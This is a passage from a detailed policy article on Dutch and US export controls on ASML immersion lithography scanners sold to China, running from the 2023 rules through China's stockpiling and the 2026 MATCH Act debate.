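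A further provision prohibited Americans from helping such factories without a licence, even with goods not covered by US export controls. ASML could still sell a 1980Di to an advanced factory, but its American employees could not help ship, install or service it. In October 2023, BIS exempted people working for companies based in the United States or allied countries, reasoning that those countries had, or might introduce, suitable controls of their own.

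### The Dutch limit of 1.50 nm

In late January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on restricting chipmaking equipment but published no text. Japan's part took effect on 23 July, when it began requiring licences to export immersion scanners to any region. In a March letter, the Dutch government told parliament that it had held talks with international partners and would control the "most advanced" immersion lithography, but it did not define the phrase. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), ASML took it to mean the NXT:2000i and later models.

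The regulation came out on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. It was a national measure because the European Union's common list did not cover these machines, and EU law lets a member state add goods to the list for reasons of public security. The text, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in the official gazette *Staatscourant*, prohibits exports without a licence from the trade minister. It covers scanners with a wavelength of 193 nm or more that pass two tests:

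- The finest feature the scanner can print is 45 nm or less, calculated as 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture.
- The maximum dedicated-chuck overlay is 1.50 nm or less.

The first test separates immersion scanners from dry ones. An immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35 comes out at 35.7 nm, and a dry one with an aperture of 0.93 at 51.9 nm. All the immersion models from the 1980Di to the 2050i have the same result, so only the overlay test can tell them apart. ASML specifies 1.4 nm for the NXT:2000i and 1.6 nm for the NXT:1980Di. The 2000i therefore needed a licence, and the 1980Di missed the threshold by a tenth of a nanometre. (Its matched-machine overlay of 2.5 nm plays no part in either country's rules.)

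The threshold falls exactly between two products, where ASML had predicted in March that it would. It does not mark where 7nm production becomes possible, since Patel and colleagues believed that TSMC had used the 1980i family for its own 7nm process. Any Chinese factory, including SMIC's most advanced ones, could still buy a 1980Di.

The minister wrote in the regulation that chips made with this equipment can contribute to advanced weapons, so the government needs to know in advance who will use each machine and for what. She also wanted a narrow rule. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) quotes her as saying she had addressed the main vulnerabilities "without causing unnecessary disruption to the global manufacture of chips". Officially, the measure was not directed at any country, but the Chinese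 embassy called it "an abuse of export control measures", according to the report Chen posted. In *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, Bits&Chips expected the government to reject applications for China and cited a Reuters report that Washington was still not satisfied.

The rejections did not come immediately. ASML said it had licences to ship the NXT:2000i and later models until the end of 2023 (Global Times, *ASML obtains licenses to continue chip tool export to China*, 2023). Li (2023) reported that the company expected to receive hardly any licences for Chinese customers after that.

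### The US rule of October 2023

BIS announced its next rule on 17 October 2023, seven weeks after Huawei launched the phone containing the Kirin 9000S. The rule took effect on 17 November. It put immersion scanners on the US control list in two groups, using the same resolution test as the Dutch regulation. The first group has a maximum dedicated-chuck overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which is also the Dutch limit. The second has an overlay "greater than 1.50 nm but less than or equal to 2.4 nm", a range that includes the NXT:1980Di at 1.6 nm.

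Listing the machine would have had little effect on its own, because a scanner built in the Netherlands with less than 25% US content remained outside US law. BIS therefore set the de minimis share at zero for the second group, so that a single American component was enough. This applied only under two conditions:

1. The buyer would use the scanner to develop or produce advanced logic chips, meaning processors and similar chips with non-planar transistors (such as fins) or a process of 16/14nm or smaller.
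2. The country that first exported the scanner did not have it on its own control list.

BIS noted that Japan already controlled immersion scanners, so the zero share did not apply to Japanese machines. The Netherlands controlled the first group but not the second, so BIS needed the zero share only for the second.

Suppose that an SMIC factory making the Kirin 9000S on the N+2 process orders a 1980Di. The chips count as advanced because their transistors have fins and the process is well below 14nm. The zero share therefore applies, which brings the scanner under US law, and ASML needs a US licence. BIS reviews applications for China with a presumption of denial. It presumes approval for factories owned by companies based in the United States or an allied country, but SMIC's factories don't qualify.

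If a factory making 28nm chips orders an identical machine, the usual 25% share applies instead of the zero share, because these chips have flat transistors and do not count as advanced. The scanner therefore stays outside US law, and ASML can ship it without US permission.

BIS also counts certain memory chips as advanced, such as flash memory with 128 or more layers, but it limited the zero share to logic chips, so a Chinese memory factory could still buy a 1980Di from the Netherlands under this rule. A building with both a 7nm line and a 28nm line was harder to classify. The general US ban on supplying advanced factories covers the whole building but applies only to goods already under US law, while the zero share depends on what the scanner itself will make. On a strict reading, ASML could have supplied the 28nm line, but it would have been hard to show that the scanner would never work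 on a 7nm wafer.

ASML chief executive Peter Wennink told analysts that only "a handful of fabs" would lose access to the 1980 and that most Chinese buyers would need no licence, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) likewise referred to "a limited number of fabs in China". Neither named the factories. Chipmakers and their suppliers had asked BIS to publish a list of restricted factories, partly because two exporters could investigate the same Chinese factory and reach different conclusions. BIS replied that it preferred to name companies where it could, but that any list would be incomplete and exporters would still have to make their own checks.

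### Licensing moves back to The Hague

On 1 January 2024, ASML announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had partly withdrawn a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners in 2023, affecting "a small number of customers in China". The regulation allows the minister to withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy. Verdict cited reports of US pressure on ASML.

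The withdrawal made the 1980Di more important, although it did not cover that machine. Most Chinese factories could no longer get the newer models, so the NXT:1980i family was the best available to them from ASML. ASML also said the US government had confirmed, in discussions about the October rule, that the limits on "mid critical" immersion scanners applied to a limited number of advanced production sites.

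The Dutch government extended its export controls on 7 September 2024. The amended regulation, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), in the *Staatscourant*, added scanners with a dedicated-chuck overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, the same range as in the US rule. The control applies whatever the buyer makes, so ASML needs a licence to ship these scanners to a 28nm factory as well as a 7nm one, in China or anywhere else outside the European Union.

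This ended US licensing of these scanners without a new decision in Washington. Because the Netherlands now had the machine on its own list, the second condition for the zero share was no longer met, and the ordinary 25% threshold again applied to the 1980Di. ASML cited this US provision in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) and said the company would now apply for NXT:1970i and 1980i export licenses to the Dutch government "rather than the US government". It welcomed the more uniform approach, called the step a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances.

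Trade minister Reinette Klever cited security in the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), saying technological advances had increased the risks of exporting this equipment, "especially in the current geopolitical context". The amended regulation explains that these scanners, too, can be relevant to making chips for advanced military uses. Neither text mentions SMIC or the American rule. teiss' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* gave a more practical explanation, that the move should ease tension between the two governments over tools the United States had been controlling unilaterally.

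For Chinese buyers, the new Dutch system was broader than the American one but formally less strict. The 28nm factory now needed a licence for the first time, while the 7nm factory no longer faced a presumption of denial, since the Dutch government promised to judge applications case by case and stressed that this was "not an export ban". It would be surprising, though, if the Dutch government had approved a sale that the US had been blocking.

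The government expected only nine applications at first and five a year after that. These numbers are a poor guide to how many machines were involved, because one licence can cover many shipments. For example, the licence that the government had partly withdrawn by the start of 2024 covered two models and several customers.

### The exemption for Dutch exports in December 2024

On 2 December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued rules that could have put Dutch scanners back under US control. They rely on the foreign direct product principle, which extends US law to foreign products made with American technology, even if they contain no American parts. Under *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a listed type of machine can qualify if it contains a chip made with US-derived tools. BIS thinks these tools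 are so common in chip factories that exporters should assume any chip was made with them. A modern scanner contains chips, so it would almost certainly meet the definition.

There are two such rules. One covers the most advanced equipment going anywhere in China, and the other covers equipment going to specially marked companies on the Entity List. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts sixteen of these companies, nine of them new to the list. BIS moved the NXT:1980i class to a different category, which comes under the second rule, so the US was still restricting particular buyers of the 1980Di.

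BIS exempted countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments belong to the international control arrangements and have the authority to control this equipment themselves. ASML therefore needs a Dutch licence, but not a US one, to ship a 1980Di from the Netherlands to one of the sixteen companies.

Despite the exemption, ASML needs a US licence to send the scanner to one of these companies from a country outside a group of close US allies. Transferring a scanner already in China from another user to one of these companies also requires a licence. Moving it from a warehouse to the factory that originally ordered it does not count as such a transfer.

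ASML said that exports of immersion scanners to "these specific locations could also be affected" if the Dutch authorities made a similar security assessment (Euronews, 2024), which confirms that the decision remained with the Dutch government. ASML left its 2025 forecast unchanged, with China providing around 20% of sales.

### Controlling factories or the whole country

A control on particular factories works only if the machines and wafers stay where the exporter thinks they are. One respondent to BIS's 2022 rules warned that Chinese chipmakers might resell part or all of a production line to a company making military products, and doubted that the US government could control what happened to equipment after delivery. BIS agreed that transfers within China were a concern, but replied that these already required authorisation, that suppliers usually had staff on site, and that Chinese import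 certificates helped officials trace some machines.

These safeguards are weaker for a scanner that stays in its original building. A 1980Di in a 28nm factory can already print 7nm-class layers, so the factory's owner may be able to change what it produces without moving the scanner. ASML's engineers might notice the change, but Patel and colleagues had already accused SMIC of misleading other suppliers in this way.

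Wafers are also easier to move than scanners. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack a Mole* described a bridge for carrying wafers between neighbouring SMIC buildings, only one of which was under strict controls. A chipmaker with such a connection could expose some layers of a 7nm wafer in the unrestricted building. Switching scanners worsens the overlay, which would matter most for the densest layers. The coarser wiring tolerates more error, and exposing it in the unrestricted building would free the restricted factory's scanners for the difficult layers.

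BIS responded to this problem in December 2024. It had previously treated each building as a separate facility. Under the new guidance, if wafers can pass between two connected buildings and one of them makes advanced chips, an exporter must treat both as advanced unless BIS accepts evidence to the contrary. BIS also warned exporters about customers who share managers with a blacklisted company, and about requests to service a machine altered for more advanced work.

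With these changes, the US government in effect admitted that its earlier rules were too easy to get around. The new rules do not bind ASML when it ships a 1980Di from the Netherlands under a Dutch licence. The Dutch regulation requires applicants to name the end user and final destination, and the minister can attach conditions to a licence. But the regulation covers only exports from the European Union and has no equivalent of the American provisions on transfers inside China.

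A nationwide ban would remove the need to judge what each new scanner is for. Its main drawback is that ordinary chips need immersion scanners too. The tightest wiring in a 28nm process has a pitch of about 90 nm. By the same formula as before, with a k1 of 0.27, a dry scanner can print a pitch of about 112 nm in one exposure and an immersion scanner about 77 nm. Without immersion, a factory would need double patterning even for 28nm chips, which go into many products with no military purpose. Both governments wanted to avoid this kind of damage. BIS described its policy as a "scalpel approach" and said it had designed the rules to have little effect on global commercial supply chains.

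Suppliers also told BIS that broad controls encourage customers to replace American components and machines with foreign ones. This objection is serious when one country acts alone, but it is weaker for immersion scanners because only ASML and Japan's Nikon sell them in quantity. If the Dutch and Japanese governments joined the controls, Chinese factories would have few alternatives until domestic scanners improved.

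The critics are probably right that controls on individual factories could not reliably keep new 1980Dis out of 7nm production. Whether a nationwide ban is better depends on how much harm to ordinary chipmaking a government will accept to prevent this use. The Dutch licence requirement allows either policy, since the Dutch government can refuse every Chinese application or only those from factories it distrusts.

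## China's stock of scanners and the dispute over sales and servicing (2023–2026)

As the controls tightened, Chinese chipmakers stocked up on immersion scanners. China bought 26% of those ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from ASML and four other equipment makers. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while those for the NXT:2050i and 2100i, which by then needed a Dutch licence, fell to zero.

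The purchases were large enough to affect trade statistics. In the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir attributed a surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands to a rush to buy from ASML "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". The rush lasted longer than ASML expected. In 2024 its chief executive predicted China would account for "a bit over 25%" of system sales in 2025, but the actual share was 33%.

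### How many scanners China has

The most detailed count comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants a complete ban on selling immersion scanners to China. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reported the estimate of 343 machines in October. About 270 belong to the NXT:1980i family, 22 are NXT:2050i models and about 45 are older models. Sources disagree about the other six. *Großeinkauf* (WinFuture, 2026) lists them as NXT:2000i models, while *Liczby nie kłamią. Chiny zrobiły zapasy przed sankcjami* (Banasiak, 2026) lists them as NXT:2100i models.

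The total covers everything that Chinese-owned companies have imported since 2012 but leaves out foreign-owned factories in China. Banasiak stresses that CTS did not confirm how many of the machines are working. Some may be waiting for a factory to open, and owners may have stripped others for parts.

CTS estimates that Chinese companies received about 90 scanners of the 1980i family in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion, or about €65 million each. By that estimate, two thirds of China's 1980i stock arrived in those two years.

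ASML's published accounts cannot confirm these numbers, as WinFuture points out, but they allow a rough check. ASML delivered 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025. The House committee's 70% share for 2024 works out at about 90 machines, the same as the CTS figure. The CTS figure should be lower, because it excludes foreign-owned factories in China, which the committee's share appears to include. CTS may have derived its figure from the same percentage, in which case the two sources are not independent and 90 is slightly too high.

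The figure for 2025 is harder to check. It would amount to 68% of ASML's immersion scanners that year, yet China's share of the value of all ASML systems fell from 41% to 33%. Both can be true, because EUV scanners cost more than twice as much as immersion scanners and all go to other countries.

If the estimates are right, the Dutch licence requirement of September 2024 barely reduced sales in its first full year. The Dutch government must have approved most of the machines Chinese companies wanted, presumably because the buyers said they made ordinary chips. But if CTS applied a similar percentage to both years, the total looks steady partly because of that method.

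ASML's sales to China dropped in 2026. China's share of the company's system sales was 19% in the first quarter and 14% in the second. Dutch officials may have become stricter, or Chinese factories may have had enough machines for the time being. ASML still expected China to provide about 20% of its revenue for the year, which would require stronger sales there in the second half.

### What the stock could print

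How much 7nm-class production these scanners could support depends partly on how many exposures each can make. The NXT:1980Di is rated at 275 wafers an hour, but factories don't run scanners at full speed all the time. In their 2023 estimate of SMIC's capacity, Patel and colleagues assumed 165 wafers an hour, or 60% of the rating. At that rate, one scanner makes about 120,000 exposures in a 730-hour month.

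The number of finished wafers depends on how many of those exposures each one needs. Van den Brink's forecast for ASML was 34 immersion steps for a 7nm chip, and Patel and colleagues assumed 60. One scanner therefore supports between 2,000 and 3,500 wafers a month. (None of these inputs is a measurement from a Chinese factory.)

At that rate, 10 to 18 scanners would be enough for 35,000 wafers a month, the capacity an industry source attributed to SMIC in 2023. That is at most 7% of the 1980i machines China has imported. If all 270 were used only for 7nm work, they could support 540,000 to 960,000 wafers a month, far more than anyone thinks China can make.

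Most of the machines are used to make other chips. SMIC was among the largest buyers, but so were the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and factories making 28nm chips need immersion scanners too. Van den Brink counted six demanding exposures for a 28nm chip, so switching a scanner to 7nm reduces 28nm output by about 20,000 wafers a month. SMIC's newer N+3 process also uses more patterning steps than N+2, which further lowers the output per scanner.

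Scanners are evidently just one of several bottlenecks. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had expanded only a little since 2020, despite its many scanner imports. A 7nm line also needs etching, deposition and inspection machines, many of them American and barred from advanced Chinese factories since 2022. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which some analysts consider the tighter limit. Yields are low too, so many of the chips on each wafer are useless.

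A ban on new sales would therefore do little to limit 7nm output for some years, as long as Chinese companies can switch existing scanners to 7nm production and keep them running.

### Servicing and upgrades

The scanners are difficult to keep running because each must position wafers to within a couple of nanometres thousands of times a day while its laser, optics and moving stages wear and drift. Engineers replace parts, recalibrate the machine and update the software that corrects its errors. *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis by the policy consultancy Capstone, concludes that this work is so frequent and complex that restricting it could degrade China's installed scanners over time.

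ASML does much of this work itself. It has a repair centre in Beijing that is undergoing a major upgrade, according to news reports cited by the House committee. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei. None of the applications the committee saw had been approved. ASML could still support both companies from the Netherlands, where most of its exports did not need US permission.

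Chinese factories have also learned to do some of the work without ASML, as shown by upgrades the Financial Times reported in December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, factories including SMIC's used reverse engineering and grey-market parts to improve overlay.

This suggests that a cut-off would hurt less than its supporters hope. With hundreds of similar machines in the country, owners could also strip some for parts to keep the others running. But maintaining a whole fleet for years is harder than replacing a stage, and the parts came partly from a second-hand market that exporters' governments could try to close. A service ban would probably reduce the machines' accuracy and working hours gradually, affecting the densest chip layers first.

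### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026. It would ban the sale of immersion scanners to all of China, so a factory making 28nm chips would lose access along with one making 7nm chips. The bill also covers machines for cryogenic etching, which cuts deep holes at very low temperatures, and the House draft extends to components (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank that supports the bill, says factories in China controlled by American or allied companies could keep buying.

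Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the House version names five Chinese companies that would face restrictions by law, including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the United States would extend its foreign direct product rule to machines from those countries. In effect, the Netherlands would lose the exemption it has had since December 2024, and ASML would need US permission to ship from its own country.

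The MATCH Act would be harder to reverse than Commerce Department rules, which can change with each administration, because only Congress can repeal a statute. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* regards this near-permanence as one of the bill's most important features.

Sources disagree on how the House and Senate versions of the bill treated servicing. In April, CNAS described the two texts together and wrote that the bill would prohibit both sales and servicing for advanced Chinese factories. In November, *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026), attributed the end of servicing to the Senate version alone. The House may have softened its text in between.

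The difference became less important during negotiations. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies such as ASML would now need US permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. This compromise returns to the executive some of the discretion that the bill was meant to remove. An administration could re-create the ban by refusing every application, but Capstone describes the White House as increasingly conciliatory towards China, so it might well approve some.

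By July, lawmakers had moved to put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

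On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the three measures for the first time. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to include them in the defence bill. As of 5 December, the MATCH Act was not yet law. Congress was aiming for a final vote on the defence bill before its holiday recess, according to 葉's Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026).

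### The case for the bill and the European objections

The sponsors argue that controls on individual factories have failed. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee and co-sponsored the bill, said it would "close loopholes", according to LatestLY's *Bipartisan MATCH Act aims to tighten chip export controls*. His committee reported that in 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list, while the three largest American equipment makers together sold $786 million. (The committee did not allege that any of these sales were illegal.) The figures partly support Moolenaar, because American companies were losing business to foreign ones while China kept its access to machines, although ASML's scanners have no American competitor.

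Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the effort in the Senate, says that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to hold back its domestic chip industry. CNAS similarly argues that the United States can keep its lead in computing power for AI only if it closes the gaps in equipment controls.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the American bill's "long-arm" jurisdiction, which it considers unacceptable, and insists that each country should decide its own export controls. Members of the Dutch parliament took the same position in November, and some called for European measures to protect ASML, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese news site 快科技. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should agree on controls through consultation. A senior European official told reporters that when the EU complained, the White House answered only that Congress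 was acting on its own.

JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, 葉 reports. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. China could also retaliate. In April 2026 it combined its export controls and anti-sanctions powers into a single framework. It would almost certainly use this framework more if the United States passed sweeping legislation against Chinese chipmakers and their suppliers, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. China has already restricted exports of many critical minerals.

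Whether a ban would work is a separate question from the objection to extraterritorial reach. The Netherlands could refuse every Chinese application under its existing rules, and the security effect would be the same whichever government made the decision. But a ban imposed from abroad would depend on Dutch cooperation, because ASML's machines, engineers and spare parts are in the Netherlands or pass through it.

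### Would ending service expose the machines?

@lithos_graphein, who claims 30 years in the field, argues that cutting off service would give China the technology it most lacks. ASML would stop servicing about 350 immersion scanners, worth more than $25 billion by this estimate. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company developing Chinese scanners, could take over the service contracts and study the machines part by part. It would also gain the stream of data from the scanners, which even their owners cannot see and ASML uses to improve its designs.

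This argument is partly persuasive. A factory that depends on ASML has good reason not to let a rival open its machines, and that reason disappears once ASML leaves. Maintaining a large fleet would also teach Chinese engineers how the parts fail and how to fix them, which they could not learn by taking apart a single scanner. But the argument assumes that they could access the hidden data, and Chinese factories are already reverse-engineering parts while ASML is still there.

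Having access to a scanner is also far short of being able to build one. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report of an unsuccessful Chinese attempt to reverse-engineer an ASML scanner, and warned that such efforts can destroy the machine. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) discusses the limits of physical access as a means of copying EUV machines, though an immersion scanner is older technology and should be easier to copy. ASML itself relies on a single supplier for lenses, the German company Zeiss, and the House committee notes that Chinese equipment makers lack optics of that quality.

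The danger is real, but it comes almost entirely from ending service rather than from banning new sales. Licensed servicing would reduce it if the US government approved enough licences to keep ASML's engineers in the factories.

### Chinese immersion scanners

ASML has repeatedly called the MATCH Act a bad idea and says a forced cut-off would speed up Chinese equipment makers' progress. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise argues that export controls fund the industry they are supposed to hold back.

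CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces China's ambition to do without foreign chipmaking equipment to long before the United States expanded its restrictions. A 2015 government roadmap set 2025 as the target for producing immersion scanners at home. According to the House committee, China missed that target despite three state investment funds with a combined $100 billion for chips. The committee suspects that Chinese equipment makers already have about as much money as they can use, so more may not help much.

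SMIC began testing an immersion scanner from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng in September 2025, before the MATCH Act was introduced. The plan was to use it in production from 2027. The scanner reportedly prints 28nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7nm with multipatterning. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* notes that the companies have not confirmed this, shown a machine or disclosed its speed or overlay. Without those last two figures, outsiders cannot judge whether it could replace an NXT:1980Di.

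Aishengna, which the state set up in August 2023 with about $1 billion in capital, has gone further. It is thought to have absorbed engineers from Yuliangsheng and another Chinese scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that Aishengna had started mass production, although the output planned for 2026 is low for mass production. The targets are about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026).

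Few rigorous public forecasts of China's progress exist, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Published dates differ by up to a decade, partly because they refer to different milestones. The bank UBS expects China to make immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, TNW reports. A Tom's Hardware headline gives 2038 for the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7nm. Aishengna could meet UBS's forecast with machines good enough for 28nm chips but too slow or inaccurate for dense 7nm layers, so the later date is more relevant to Huawei's processors.

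The most convincing part of ASML's claim concerns customers. @lithos_graphein points out that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, yet advanced factories do not buy them. A new Chinese supplier faces the same reluctance, and it needs factories to use its early machines so that it can find and fix their faults. A ban would give SMIC little choice but to use those machines.

It would probably speed up the development of Chinese scanners, though no one knows by how much. In the meantime, China would have far fewer new machines. At 20 scanners a year, Aishengna would need more than four years to deliver as many as Chinese companies reportedly bought from ASML in 2025.
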